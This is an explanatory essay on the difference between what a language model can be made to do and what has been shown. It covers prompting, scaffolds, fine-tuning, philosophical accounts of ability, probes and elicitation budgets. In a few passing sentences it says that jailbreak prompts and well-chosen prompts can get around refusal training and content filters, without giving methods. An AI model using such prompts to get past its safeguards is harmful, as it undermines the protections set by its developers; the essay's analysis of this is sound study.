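# Latent and expressed capability in AI models, and what surprise after release is about

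## Background: how a finished model can be made to do more

A latent capability of an AI model is a task that the finished model would do reliably under some admissible method, whether or not anyone has found that method. An expressed capability is a task that somebody has got the model to do by a given date. The two can differ because developers train a network on very large amounts of text and find out afterwards what it can do, rather than building in each ability separately. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed", and notes that long after training, researchers can find simple techniques that greatly improve its results on certain tasks.

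When that happens, people tend to say that the model has gained an ability, though the model itself may not have changed. To tell whether it has, we need to know what a model is once training ends and what people can do with it afterwards.

### What training leaves behind

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines such a model as a function

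$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, the full stock of tokens. Every text of finite length that one can build from that stock belongs to $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$, and each element of $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ gives every token a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Some text goes in, and out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely it is to come next.

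The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the others. A large model has billions or trillions of them. They start random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. The first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. A second phase, post-training, refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, after which the adjusting stops. Below, a fixed model means a trained network whose weights do not change between two tests.

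One run of the function yields probabilities for a single token. To get a whole answer, software picks a token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in, until a special stop token comes up. The probability of an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, by the chain rule that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point:

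$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities, two calls with the same prompt can return different answers, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains. The software can instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

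Running the function does not alter $\theta$, so a model that has answered a million questions has the same weights as before, unless the developer has trained it further. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just produced, so a few early words can change everything that comes after them.

### Ways to get more from it

One can intervene by changing the prompt $x$, sampling $y$ more than once, inserting text from elsewhere while the model is generating $y$, or changing $\theta$. Elicitation is the search for methods that bring out a capability.

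Prompting changes only the input $x$, not the weights. A user can reword the question, attach useful documents, or put a few solved examples before the question. Using solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and using none is called zero-shot prompting. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the one-time training cost of few-shot prompting at zero. The examples do make the input longer on every call.

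Because a model's answers can vary randomly, one can also ask the same question many times and choose among the answers, for instance by taking the most common. This needs no training either, though some versions train a verifier, a network that rates the candidate answers. In one version that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and the software submitted the highest-rated one. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the computation used to train the original model, and producing each answer took some 200 times as much computation as before.

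When a model gains the use of a tool, its weights $\theta$ may or may not have changed, so each case has to be checked. A language model only outputs text, so it needs other software to connect it to a calculator or a search engine. In the loop that Liu describes, the model outputs a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding program runs the search, appends the result to the text, and lets the model continue. This loop does not change $\theta$. But the model has to produce well-formed requests, and developers have sometimes trained it to do so. Toolformer, a model that uses tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, learned to use them through fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues estimate took 0.1% as much computation as pre-training.

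More generally, a scaffold is software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its outputs, gives it tools or runs it in loops. Liu calls this a harness. Rethlas, one of the systems in Liu's notes, runs a model in two roles on research problems in mathematics. In the first role, the model writes a candidate proof. In the second, it checks the proof in a fresh context that excludes the working behind it, and returns a list of errors and gaps. The loop repeats until the list is empty. Liu stresses that improving a harness leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

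Almost everyone uses models through some scaffold. The big chat websites supply web search, code execution and memory. Liu compares a "model alone" with the same model inside Rethlas, but the "model alone" is the company's web interface at its strongest setting, so it has a scaffold too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, filters and web access.

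Fine-tuning is the one method on this list that changes the weights by definition. It continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or with rewards for good outputs, replacing $\theta$ with some new $\theta'$. Strictly speaking, the result is a different function, even if the developer sells it under the old name. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It is hard to tell whether a small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or adds a new one, and the fact that the weights changed does not settle the question.

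### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known case of a finished model being made to do more than it had before dates from 2022. The example is dated, but no later one is as simple.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model they used through the company's programming interface. One of their tests was MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. In one problem, the task is to work out how long Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her older sister, and eats 8 a day.

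For the baseline, the researchers put the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is" after the question, let the model continue, and took the first number it produced. For the question about Megan's candy, the output was 3 days, which is wrong.

The new method took two calls. In the first, the researchers began the answer with "Let's think step by step." and the model continued from there. It added 11 and 5 to get 16, then split the 16 pieces into two days of 8. In the second call, they gave the model the question and the reasoning it had just produced, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the first number in the output was now 2.

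Over the whole test, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, or from roughly 106 correct answers to 472. Both conditions used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. The wording of the baseline prompt perhaps lowered its score a little. With the plainer ending "The answer is", the baseline scored 22.7% and the new method 79.3%, still a gap of nearly 57 points.

Nor did any extra sentence do the job. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on the same model and test:

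| Phrase | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| (none) | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored well above the baseline, the lowest at 45.7%. The seven misleading or irrelevant phrases scored near or below the baseline.

A plausible explanation is that the model generates each token from the text before it. In the baseline, it has to give the number straight after the question, before it has written any intermediate result. With the added sentence, it has already written the 16 when it reaches the division, and every later token depends on it. The benefit was far from universal, which fits this explanation. The score fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, a set of easier problems that do not need several steps, and it also fell on a test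 of common-sense questions.

Kojima and colleagues could not inspect the model's weights. The evidence that the weights stayed the same is OpenAI's version name, which was the same in both conditions, and there is little reason to doubt it. The researchers saw the same pattern in PaLM, a Google model, whose score on MultiArith rose from 25.5% to 66.1%.

Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's score from 78.7% to 93.0% by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a program that searches for good prompts. It found a longer version of the original sentence that raised the zero-shot score from 78.7% to 82.0%.

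All this is now dated as advice to users, because developers train models to write out their reasoning by default. OpenAI explains in its documentation for GPT-5.5 that reinforcement learning, meaning training by reward, teaches its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. In some Anthropic models, users cannot switch the reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists "thinking" as always on for Claude Fable 5.2, and according to its *Migration guide*, a request to switch it off in the previous version, Fable 5.1, returns an error.

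Reasoning models gain little from being told to think step by step. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times in each condition. The instruction raised average scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, and lowered them by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against using the instruction with reasoning models because it is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance.

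In 2022, prompts got models to write out the steps with $\theta$ unchanged, and the reasoning models have the same habit built into $\theta$.

### What can change after release

Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in June somebody gets it to do something the January tests missed. The weights may have changed, since developers update their products after release, often by further fine-tuning, and may keep the same product name. The system around the weights may have changed, because somebody connected a new tool or wrote a better scaffold. Or people may have learned something since January, such as a prompt that works.

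These changes often happen together. A new scaffold usually includes something its builder has learned about the model, and a developer who hears of a useful prompt can train the next version so that it doesn't need the prompt. Readers can't tell from a headline about a model's new skill which of these changes produced it.

In the MultiArith experiment, the weights were the same in both conditions. The text around the question differed by a sentence, and the software made a second call to collect the answer. Knowledge also changed, because Kojima and colleagues now had a measured result that nobody had before. The idea was not wholly new. They credit Reynolds and McDonell with proposing a similar phrase in 2021, though that earlier work did not measure its effect across a range of tasks.

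The expressed capability of text-davinci-002 on these problems rose in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt. Its latent capability is whatever the best admissible method would achieve, whether or not anyone has found that method. A method that supplied the answers would not be admissible. On one view, the added sentence is part of the system around the model, so the system changed as well as people's knowledge. On another view, the sentence is only a way of using something that had not changed, and anyone could have typed it the day the model came out. For this case and every later surprise like it, the question is whether the change was in the weights, the system around them, or what people knew.

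## What it means for a model to possess a capability

Calling a capability latent presupposes that a model can have it before anyone has seen the model use it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine that presupposition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, asking what makes a sentence of the form "M is able to φ" true, where M is a model and φ is any task. Their subject is generic ability, which is not tied to a particular occasion, as in "Jian can hit a home run" rather than "Jian can hit one off the next pitch".

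They start with a test that they expect everyone to reject. Under this test, a model can φ if it correctly answers a single question that calls for φ, put to it in some way or other, and can't φ if it answers incorrectly. The test errs in both directions, which they illustrate with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may have guessed, and if he gets it wrong, the lighting may be at fault.

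Any better test still requires deciding what counts as doing the task. This is easy for adding two-digit numbers, where each question is a pair of numbers and success is outputting their sum. For other tasks, the scoring rule can give misleading results. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues on GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose scores on a coding task seemed to drop between updates because the newer version formatted its code in a way the scoring rule could not process. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, also cannot define an ability, because no benchmark exists for most of the things one might want a model to do.

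### Where the model ends

We need to define M before we can say what it can do. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function $p_\theta$, fixed by its architecture and weights. Their function outputs a raw score for each token, and Liu's definition uses the probabilities computed from those scores. They treat everything else as background conditions, $B$: the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, the prompt, any instructions the developer inserts before the user's first message, content filters and tools. For Kevin, the background conditions include the light in the room, the time allowed for each vase, and whether Kevin may pick it up and feel the glaze.

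Although developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, it makes sense to treat the tokenizer as a condition of the test rather than part of the model, because evaluators can vary it to see what the model can do. Researchers have raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles by splitting the text differently. Others draw a similar boundary around the model. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the "bare-bones model" from the whole system, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats wrappers, tools, retrieval, external memory and decoding as distinct components of the products people use.

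Fine-tuning, on this view, yields a new model. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training another one that happens to start from the old weights. (They add that very cheap fine-tuning can still be indirect evidence of what the original could do.)

They call the choice of where to draw a model's boundary largely conventional, and propose as a rule that whatever stays the same across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it. They also think a sufficiently complex scaffold, such as one that chains many calls together, is best treated as a change to the architecture, and so as a new model.

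The rule awkwardly implies that if every evaluator reached a model through the company's website, the website's filter would be part of the model, and the first researcher with direct access would be testing a different one. Harding and Sharadin can answer that conventions work this way, and that it does no harm as long as tests being compared use the same convention. The choice of convention doesn't matter for the prompt "Let's think step by step", since one added sentence is background by any standard. It matters more for Rethlas, the theorem-proving loop in Liu's notes, which could count as either an old model in a new harness or a new model. Counting only the weights as the model is probably the safer convention when the question is whether something changed after release, because anyone with both copies can check the weights by comparing two files.

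### Lucky successes and misleading failures

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the need for reliability with UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could output the correct answer to any question that has one. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, the chance of a particular ten-token answer is 1 in $10^{50}$. Nobody would conclude from this that UNIFORM can do algebra. Evidence of an ability comes from success across a range of suitable questions, so a few hand-picked successes are weak evidence. The degree of reliability required depends on the task. For hate speech, a single situation in which a model produces it may be cause for concern.

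Failures can also mislead, since Kevin keeps his skill at judging vases even when somebody dims the lights. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asking when a strange failure reveals a deep difference from the human mind and when it is superficial.

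There are many such cases with language models, including the prompt "Let's think step by step". Jailbreak prompts get answers from models that developers have trained to refuse. Harding and Sharadin's second requirement is therefore that an account of ability should allow the ability to stay the same when the method of eliciting it changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example involving a false-belief test, which asks what a character who believes something untrue will do. A model that has only been pre-trained may be unable to reply in the required format, yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative endings.

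Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the habit of treating every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". They compare the model to a student who knows the material but does badly in an exam because of nerves. A test can likewise make demands on a model that are unrelated to the competence being tested. For example, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to follow the instruction as well as its knowledge of grammar. Checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one tests grammar without requiring it to follow an instruction.

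Anyone who claims that a model has a capability it fails to show must find conditions in which the model does show it, or some other positive sign of it. Blaming a bad prompt is not enough, because any failure could be explained that way, and then no model could be said to lack any capability. A related complaint is that people dismiss human errors as mere failures of performance but count every error by a machine against its competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) offers two ways to treat them more evenly. One is to discount some of the machine's errors too, if they come from contingent obstacles to expressing what it has learned. The other is to count human errors as well, under matched conditions, if human performance is closer to human competence than linguists tend to assume.

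The distinction also affects how to compare two models. The same prompt may suit one and hamper the other, so giving it to both can make the comparison unfair. Harding and Sharadin would have the evaluator look for the conditions under which each model performs best.

### Why "some conditions exist" is not enough

Reliability and the distinction between competence and performance together suggest a definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis and take to be what most practitioners have in mind: M is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably succeeds at φ. In symbols, with $S$ for success and $r$ for whatever rate counts as reliable,

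$$\exists B:\ \Pr_B(S) \ge r,$$

where the probability runs over the questions that call for φ.

The word "some" makes the definition too permissive, because a prompting strategy is any rule that turns a question into an input, and such a rule can work out the answer first. For example, given the input "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model correctly outputs 57. If a rule inserts the right sum for every pair of numbers, the model will succeed every time, so by the orthodox analysis any model that can copy a number can add.

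The third requirement is therefore that success must not be a coincidence, which here includes more than luck. Kevin might get every vase right from having already seen them all with their labels, or from sorting battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

Researchers have found models using shortcuts on tests and memorising test items. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple rules of thumb explained most of this success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs and found that it had largely memorised the set.

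In a thin sense, a system is able to do whatever it has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised in 2025) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. A more demanding sense of ability requires control. The philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of someone who lacks it is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. People who ask what a model can do mostly want to know what it will do with the next question, and the thin sense is useless for predicting that.

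### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition. On their account, a model M is able to φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at φ when the best explanation of its output is that it aims at φ. They call producing such an output "trying", but say their account does not depend on whether that is the right word.

One way to test whether an output aims at φ is to change the input. If the output does aim at φ, it should change when the input changes in ways that matter to φ, and otherwise stay the same.

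Suppose the input is "What is 23 + 34?" and the output is 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. But if the input begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the output stays 57 even when 23 is replaced with 24, so it is not an attempt at addition. A better explanation is that the model is repeating the number it was told to output, which can be tested by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number. Harding and Sharadin also consider an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60. The output may happen to be 57, with a 1 in 11 chance if each number is equally likely, but it will probably change when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus", which should not matter if the model is adding.

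The evaluator has to make the change in the finished input. If the evaluator instead changes 23 to 24 and lets the cheating rule rebuild the whole prompt, the rule will insert 58, and the output will change just as it would if the model were adding.

An output can pass this test and be wrong. A model that outputs 56 for 23 + 34, 57 for 24 + 34, and 56 again when the question is reworded is adding, badly. Separating the attempt from the success lets Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. The evaluator collects many questions, runs them under several sets of background conditions, throws away every output that fails a test of aim chosen in advance, and asks whether the remaining ones are reliably correct under at least one set. With $T$ for the event that the output aims at φ, the requirement becomes

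$$\exists B:\ \Pr_B(S \mid T) \ge r.$$

An ordinary benchmark score mixes this quantity with others:

$$\Pr_B(S) = \Pr_B(T)\,\Pr_B(S \mid T) + \Pr_B(\neg T)\,\Pr_B(S \mid \neg T).$$

The last term covers successes that come from copying, memory and luck. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums, refuses 900, and answers 95 of the other 100 correctly. It scores 9.5% overall, but 95% on the sums it attempts.

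Harding and Sharadin use this to explain how different methods change a model. Putting solved examples in the prompt can raise $\Pr(T)$, because the examples show which task is wanted. Asking the model to write out its steps raises $\Pr(S \mid T)$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, makes attempts at harmful tasks much rarer. They think it leaves $\Pr(S \mid T)$ mostly unchanged for those tasks, which would explain why a well-chosen prompt can often get around the training.

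The analysis gives a fairly clear answer for the arithmetic problems of 2022. Text-davinci-002 could solve such problems on the day it came out, if the outputs that Kojima and colleagues got with eight worked examples were aimed at solving them and if 93% is reliable enough. The definition applies regardless of when somebody found the right conditions.

Harding and Sharadin list several limits of the test. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has almost nothing harmless to vary. It is often unclear how much an input must be reworded to guarantee that the model is no longer working from memory. And no test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour. For these cases, they would examine what the model computes as it produces its answer.

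### Trying, and being unable to try

The conditional account of ability is an old one. In its simplest version, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have been finding counterexamples for about seventy years, and several of them also apply to models.

The first objection is that a model cannot try to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "ability" only for agents and describes mere objects as having "dispositions", such as a glass's disposition to break. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have robust dispositions to act. Harding and Sharadin reply that people naturally say a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, or a detector is able to find a particle. Their own test of whether a model is aiming at something measures only how outputs vary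 with inputs, so one could also apply it to a pocket calculator.

The best-known early objection to the simple analysis is in Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956). G. E. Moore had suggested that "I could have" means roughly "I should have, if I had chosen". Austin considers a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because the golfer could have holed it. The golfer did try, and the claim is about conditions exactly as they were, not about whether the ball would have gone in under other conditions. So a person can have an ability, try, and fail. One standard reply is that the simple analysis describes being in a position to do the thing there and then, while the golfer who misses still has a general ability to sink short putts. Harding and Sharadin build this reply into their definition with the word "reliably", so one wrong sum does not show that a model can't add.

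Austin also discusses Moore's example of a ship, which is closer to the case of a language model. "The ship could have gone faster" supposedly means that it would have gone faster if its officers had chosen. Austin points out that the officers make this choice, not the ship. Similarly, when people say "the model could have solved it," the one who might have chosen differently is whoever wrote the prompt.

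Keith Lehrer (1968) gives a harder case, of the same kind as one Roderick Chisholm raised in 1964. A person has a pathological aversion to small round red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The person would take one if they chose to, but they are unable to choose to. The "if" sentence is therefore true even though the person lacks the ability to take a sweet.

Harding and Sharadin see that their account runs into this problem. Suppose that training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt led the tuned model to attempt any. It seems right to say that the training removed the ability. (The model before tuning is a different model, and still has it.) Yet it may be true that the tuned model would succeed if it attempted hate speech, though Harding and Sharadin are not sure that this claim has a definite truth value. In the notation above, $\Pr(T)$ is zero and $\Pr(S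 \mid T)$ is undefined. UNIFORM raises the same problem for a different reason. Its outputs change whatever one does to the input, so practically all of them fail the test of aim, which leaves practically no attempts whose reliability could be assessed. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability that a model attempts to use on only a narrow range of questions, and the procedure seems to need some minimum number of attempts.

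For the model that never attempts the task, they borrow a repair from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*. On this proposal, someone is able to φ if there is some practically available action such that, on trying to do *that*, the person φs. Reaching for a red sweet is not practically available to Lehrer's sufferer, so the sufferer is unable to take one. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure availability by probability. If $Y_\psi$ is the set of outputs that would count as doing ψ, then ψ is available, given an input $x$, to the extent that

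$$\sum_{y \in Y_\psi} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

is large. If every such output is vanishingly unlikely whatever the input, the action is unavailable and the ability is gone.

Philosophers have objected to the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes Mandelkern and colleagues for not explaining what makes an action "practically available", a phrase that already sounds like a claim about ability. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that such theories take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and that probably no conditional account will succeed. These criticisms seem fair for a theory of human ability, but they have less force for models, because one can compute the probability of an output from the weights without first knowing what the model can do.

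The drawback is that ability becomes a matter of degree. Softmax, the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so a model is certain never to produce an output only if the rule for picking tokens discards the unlikely ones, as greedy decoding does. Someone has to choose the probability below which the model counts as unable to do a task, and for a dangerous task the sensible threshold may be very low.

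### Masked abilities

Many commercial systems include a content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful outputs before the user sees them. Real filters miss some of these outputs, but a perfect one would stop the model whenever it was about to produce instructions for some harmful task.

Harding and Sharadin argue that the model can still do the task, even though the system that combines it with the filter cannot. They treat the filter as one of the background conditions, and the model succeeds under other background conditions that do not include it. Philosophers call such an ability "masked". The standard example is a crystal glass stuffed with packing material, which will not break if struck but is still just as fragile.

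This reflects the distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is far from any court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which also requires a racket, a ball and a place to stand. Similarly, the model behind a perfect filter has the general ability but lacks the specific one. Austin makes much the same point about a man who could have read Jane Austen's *Emma* last night but had no copy. "Can" sometimes refers to ability, sometimes to opportunity, and sometimes to both.

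Memorised answers can produce the reverse, good performance without the general ability. Suppose Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has already seen. Kevin will detect every forgery, but Harding and Sharadin say he has only an ability specific to that job, not the general ability to detect forgeries. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answers to every question it gets can answer those questions but lacks the general ability needed to answer new ones.

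Randolph Clarke objects to the talk of masks. He argues that if something would stop me from acting, and neither it nor its presence is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever capacity I retain. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues more broadly that theories which treat abilities as dispositions inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Clarke is concerned with free will, where it matters whether an action was up to the person. With a model behind a filter, we need to know what happens if somebody takes the filter away, so the general ability is the relevant one. The specific ability is more useful to a user who only wants to know what the product will do tomorrow.

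### When a probe finds more than the model states

The filter is outside the model. Researchers can also find information inside a model, in the numbers it computes before answering, that is missing from its answer.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied whether models register what kind of help a request calls for. They sorted requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether answering requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. They fed each request to Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They took these at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. They then trained a linear probe for each question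 on 1,600 labelled requests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and outputs yes or no depending on the sign.

On 920 new requests, the probes got all three answers right 94.02% of the time. Given an explanation of the classes and four examples, the model got all three right 68.04% of the time when asked to classify the same requests in words. The probes were right and the model's stated answers wrong for 29.6% of requests, while the reverse was true for 3.6%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

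| Model | Probe | Classifier that sees only the words | Model when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 83.26% | 68.04% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 83.26% | 59.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 83.26% | 69.46% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 83.26% | 54.35% |

Some of the gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because the classifiers learned from 1,600 labelled examples while the models saw four. The middle column gives the score of a classifier that counts words and pairs of words in the request and has no access to any language model. It still beats the answers of all four models by about 14 to 29 points. The gap therefore isn't enough to show that the models can do the classification and fail to express it.

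The hidden states seem to contain information beyond the vocabulary of the request. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data even though the answer is in the request. On these 220 requests, the Llama probes got all three answers right 60.45% of the time, against 38.64% for the word counter.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, whether the models have the capability depends on what φ is. Their standard of success can apply to internal states, so if φ is "represent what kind of help the request needs", the probes are good evidence that the models can do it. If φ is "classify the request when asked", Llama's 68% is its result under one set of background conditions, while the definition concerns the best set. Choo and colleagues used a single fixed prompt, and they say the gap does not rule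 out that the models could state the labels under a different one.

By the boundary that Harding and Sharadin draw, the 94% measures the ability of a larger system, in which the model supplies the information and the probe does the classifying. The probe adds learned numbers that are not in $\theta$, whereas in the false-belief example the researchers compared probabilities that the model itself had produced. How much the information matters to the model's own behaviour is still open, because Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use it when choosing a tool. Such a test would mean altering the hidden states and seeing whether the choice changes.

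## Drawing out a capability versus adding one

If a latent capability is anything that some method can get a model to do, and any method is allowed, then every model has every capability. A prompt can contain the answer, training can add the skill, and even a program that picks its tokens at random, like UNIFORM, will produce the right answer given enough tries.

Harding and Sharadin's test of aim rules out prompts that contain the answer. But suppose a prompt contains a grammar and a dictionary of a language that never appeared in the training data, and the model uses them to translate. Its outputs aim at translation and may well be correct, yet most people would hesitate to say that the model could translate this language all along. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, because it is unclear how much of what the new weights $\theta'$ can do should be credited to the original weights $\theta$.

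### A budget for help

Anyone who calls a capability latent therefore has to say how much help they allow. An elicitation budget is a limit on information, training and computation within which help counts as elicitation. Call it $B$, which here means a budget and no longer a set of background conditions. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a task $\tau$, define

$$L_B(\theta, \tau) = \max_{m:\ c(m) \le B} \mathrm{score}_\tau(\theta, m).$$

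A method $m$ may be a prompt, a scaffold or a round of fine-tuning, and $c(m)$ is what it adds, namely the information it contains and the computation used for training and for each answer. The score is the success rate on fresh questions, so storing the answers to an old test doesn't raise it. A capability is latent within $B$ if $L_B$ reaches whatever rate counts as reliable. The elicitation gap is $L_B$ minus the best score anyone has reached within the budget.

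The cost $c(m)$ should cover using a method but not finding it. "Let's think step by step." has 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits per character. Typing it takes a few seconds, while a blind search through all strings of that length would never finish. If $c(m)$ included the search, publishing a good prompt would raise $L_B$, and latent capability would depend on what people happen to know.

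Counting bits helps show where an ability came from. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, text-davinci-002 answered about 366 more MultiArith problems correctly, so the added sentence contained roughly half a bit for each extra correct answer. Writing down a number between 0 and 99 takes more than six bits, so the sentence can't have contained the answers, and the arithmetic must have come from the model.

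Repeated sampling needs a limit too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a measure called pass@k, under which a model solves a problem if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample has probability $q$ of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

A model that is right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Yue and colleagues keep to numbers of samples that a researcher can realistically draw, such as 128 or 1,024. A high pass@k gives a reliable method only if somebody can pick out the correct answer. Programmers can often run tests on each candidate program, but many other questions have no such check. Anyone who specifies a budget of 256 samples should therefore also specify whether it includes a checker.

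The choice of $B$ is a convention, like the boundary of the model. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get from a product might allow only prompts. Someone worried about a well-equipped company might allow fine-tuning at up to 1% of the cost of pre-training. Most of the methods in Davidson and colleagues' review needed less than that. Once someone has chosen $B$, though, the value of $L_B$ is a fact about the weights.

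### Help measured as the length of a program

The closest published relative of $L_B$ comes from a debate about the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that language models learn nearly everything in pre-training and that later training merely brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise by asking how short a program can be that gets a model to a given score:

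$$C(\tau_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_\tau(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the weights, $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, and $\delta$ is the target score. The program includes everything that somebody adds to the model, whether a prompt, a set of training examples or a file of altered parameters, so all three are measured in bits. If $B$ limits only the number of bits, $L_B$ is the highest $\delta$ that a program within that limit can reach.

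A short program doesn't always show that the model has the capability. One line of code can add two numbers without a model, so a one-line wrapper that does the addition itself would make any network look good at it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deal with this by comparing $C(\tau_\delta \mid \theta)$ with $C(\tau_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program that reaches the score without the model. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task. This is close to zero for addition but probably large for word problems, because a program without the model would have to interpret ordinary English before it could calculate anything.

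Researchers tested three open models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without help, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best score they reached by any method was 67.6%. When they started from the same network with random weights, the best was 1.1%, so the gains depended on pre-training.

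Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among those of middle length, and files of trained parameters among the longest. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only at $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or about 6 gigabytes, which is the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. A program that long could replace all the original weights, so the idea of elicitation begins to lose its meaning at that length.

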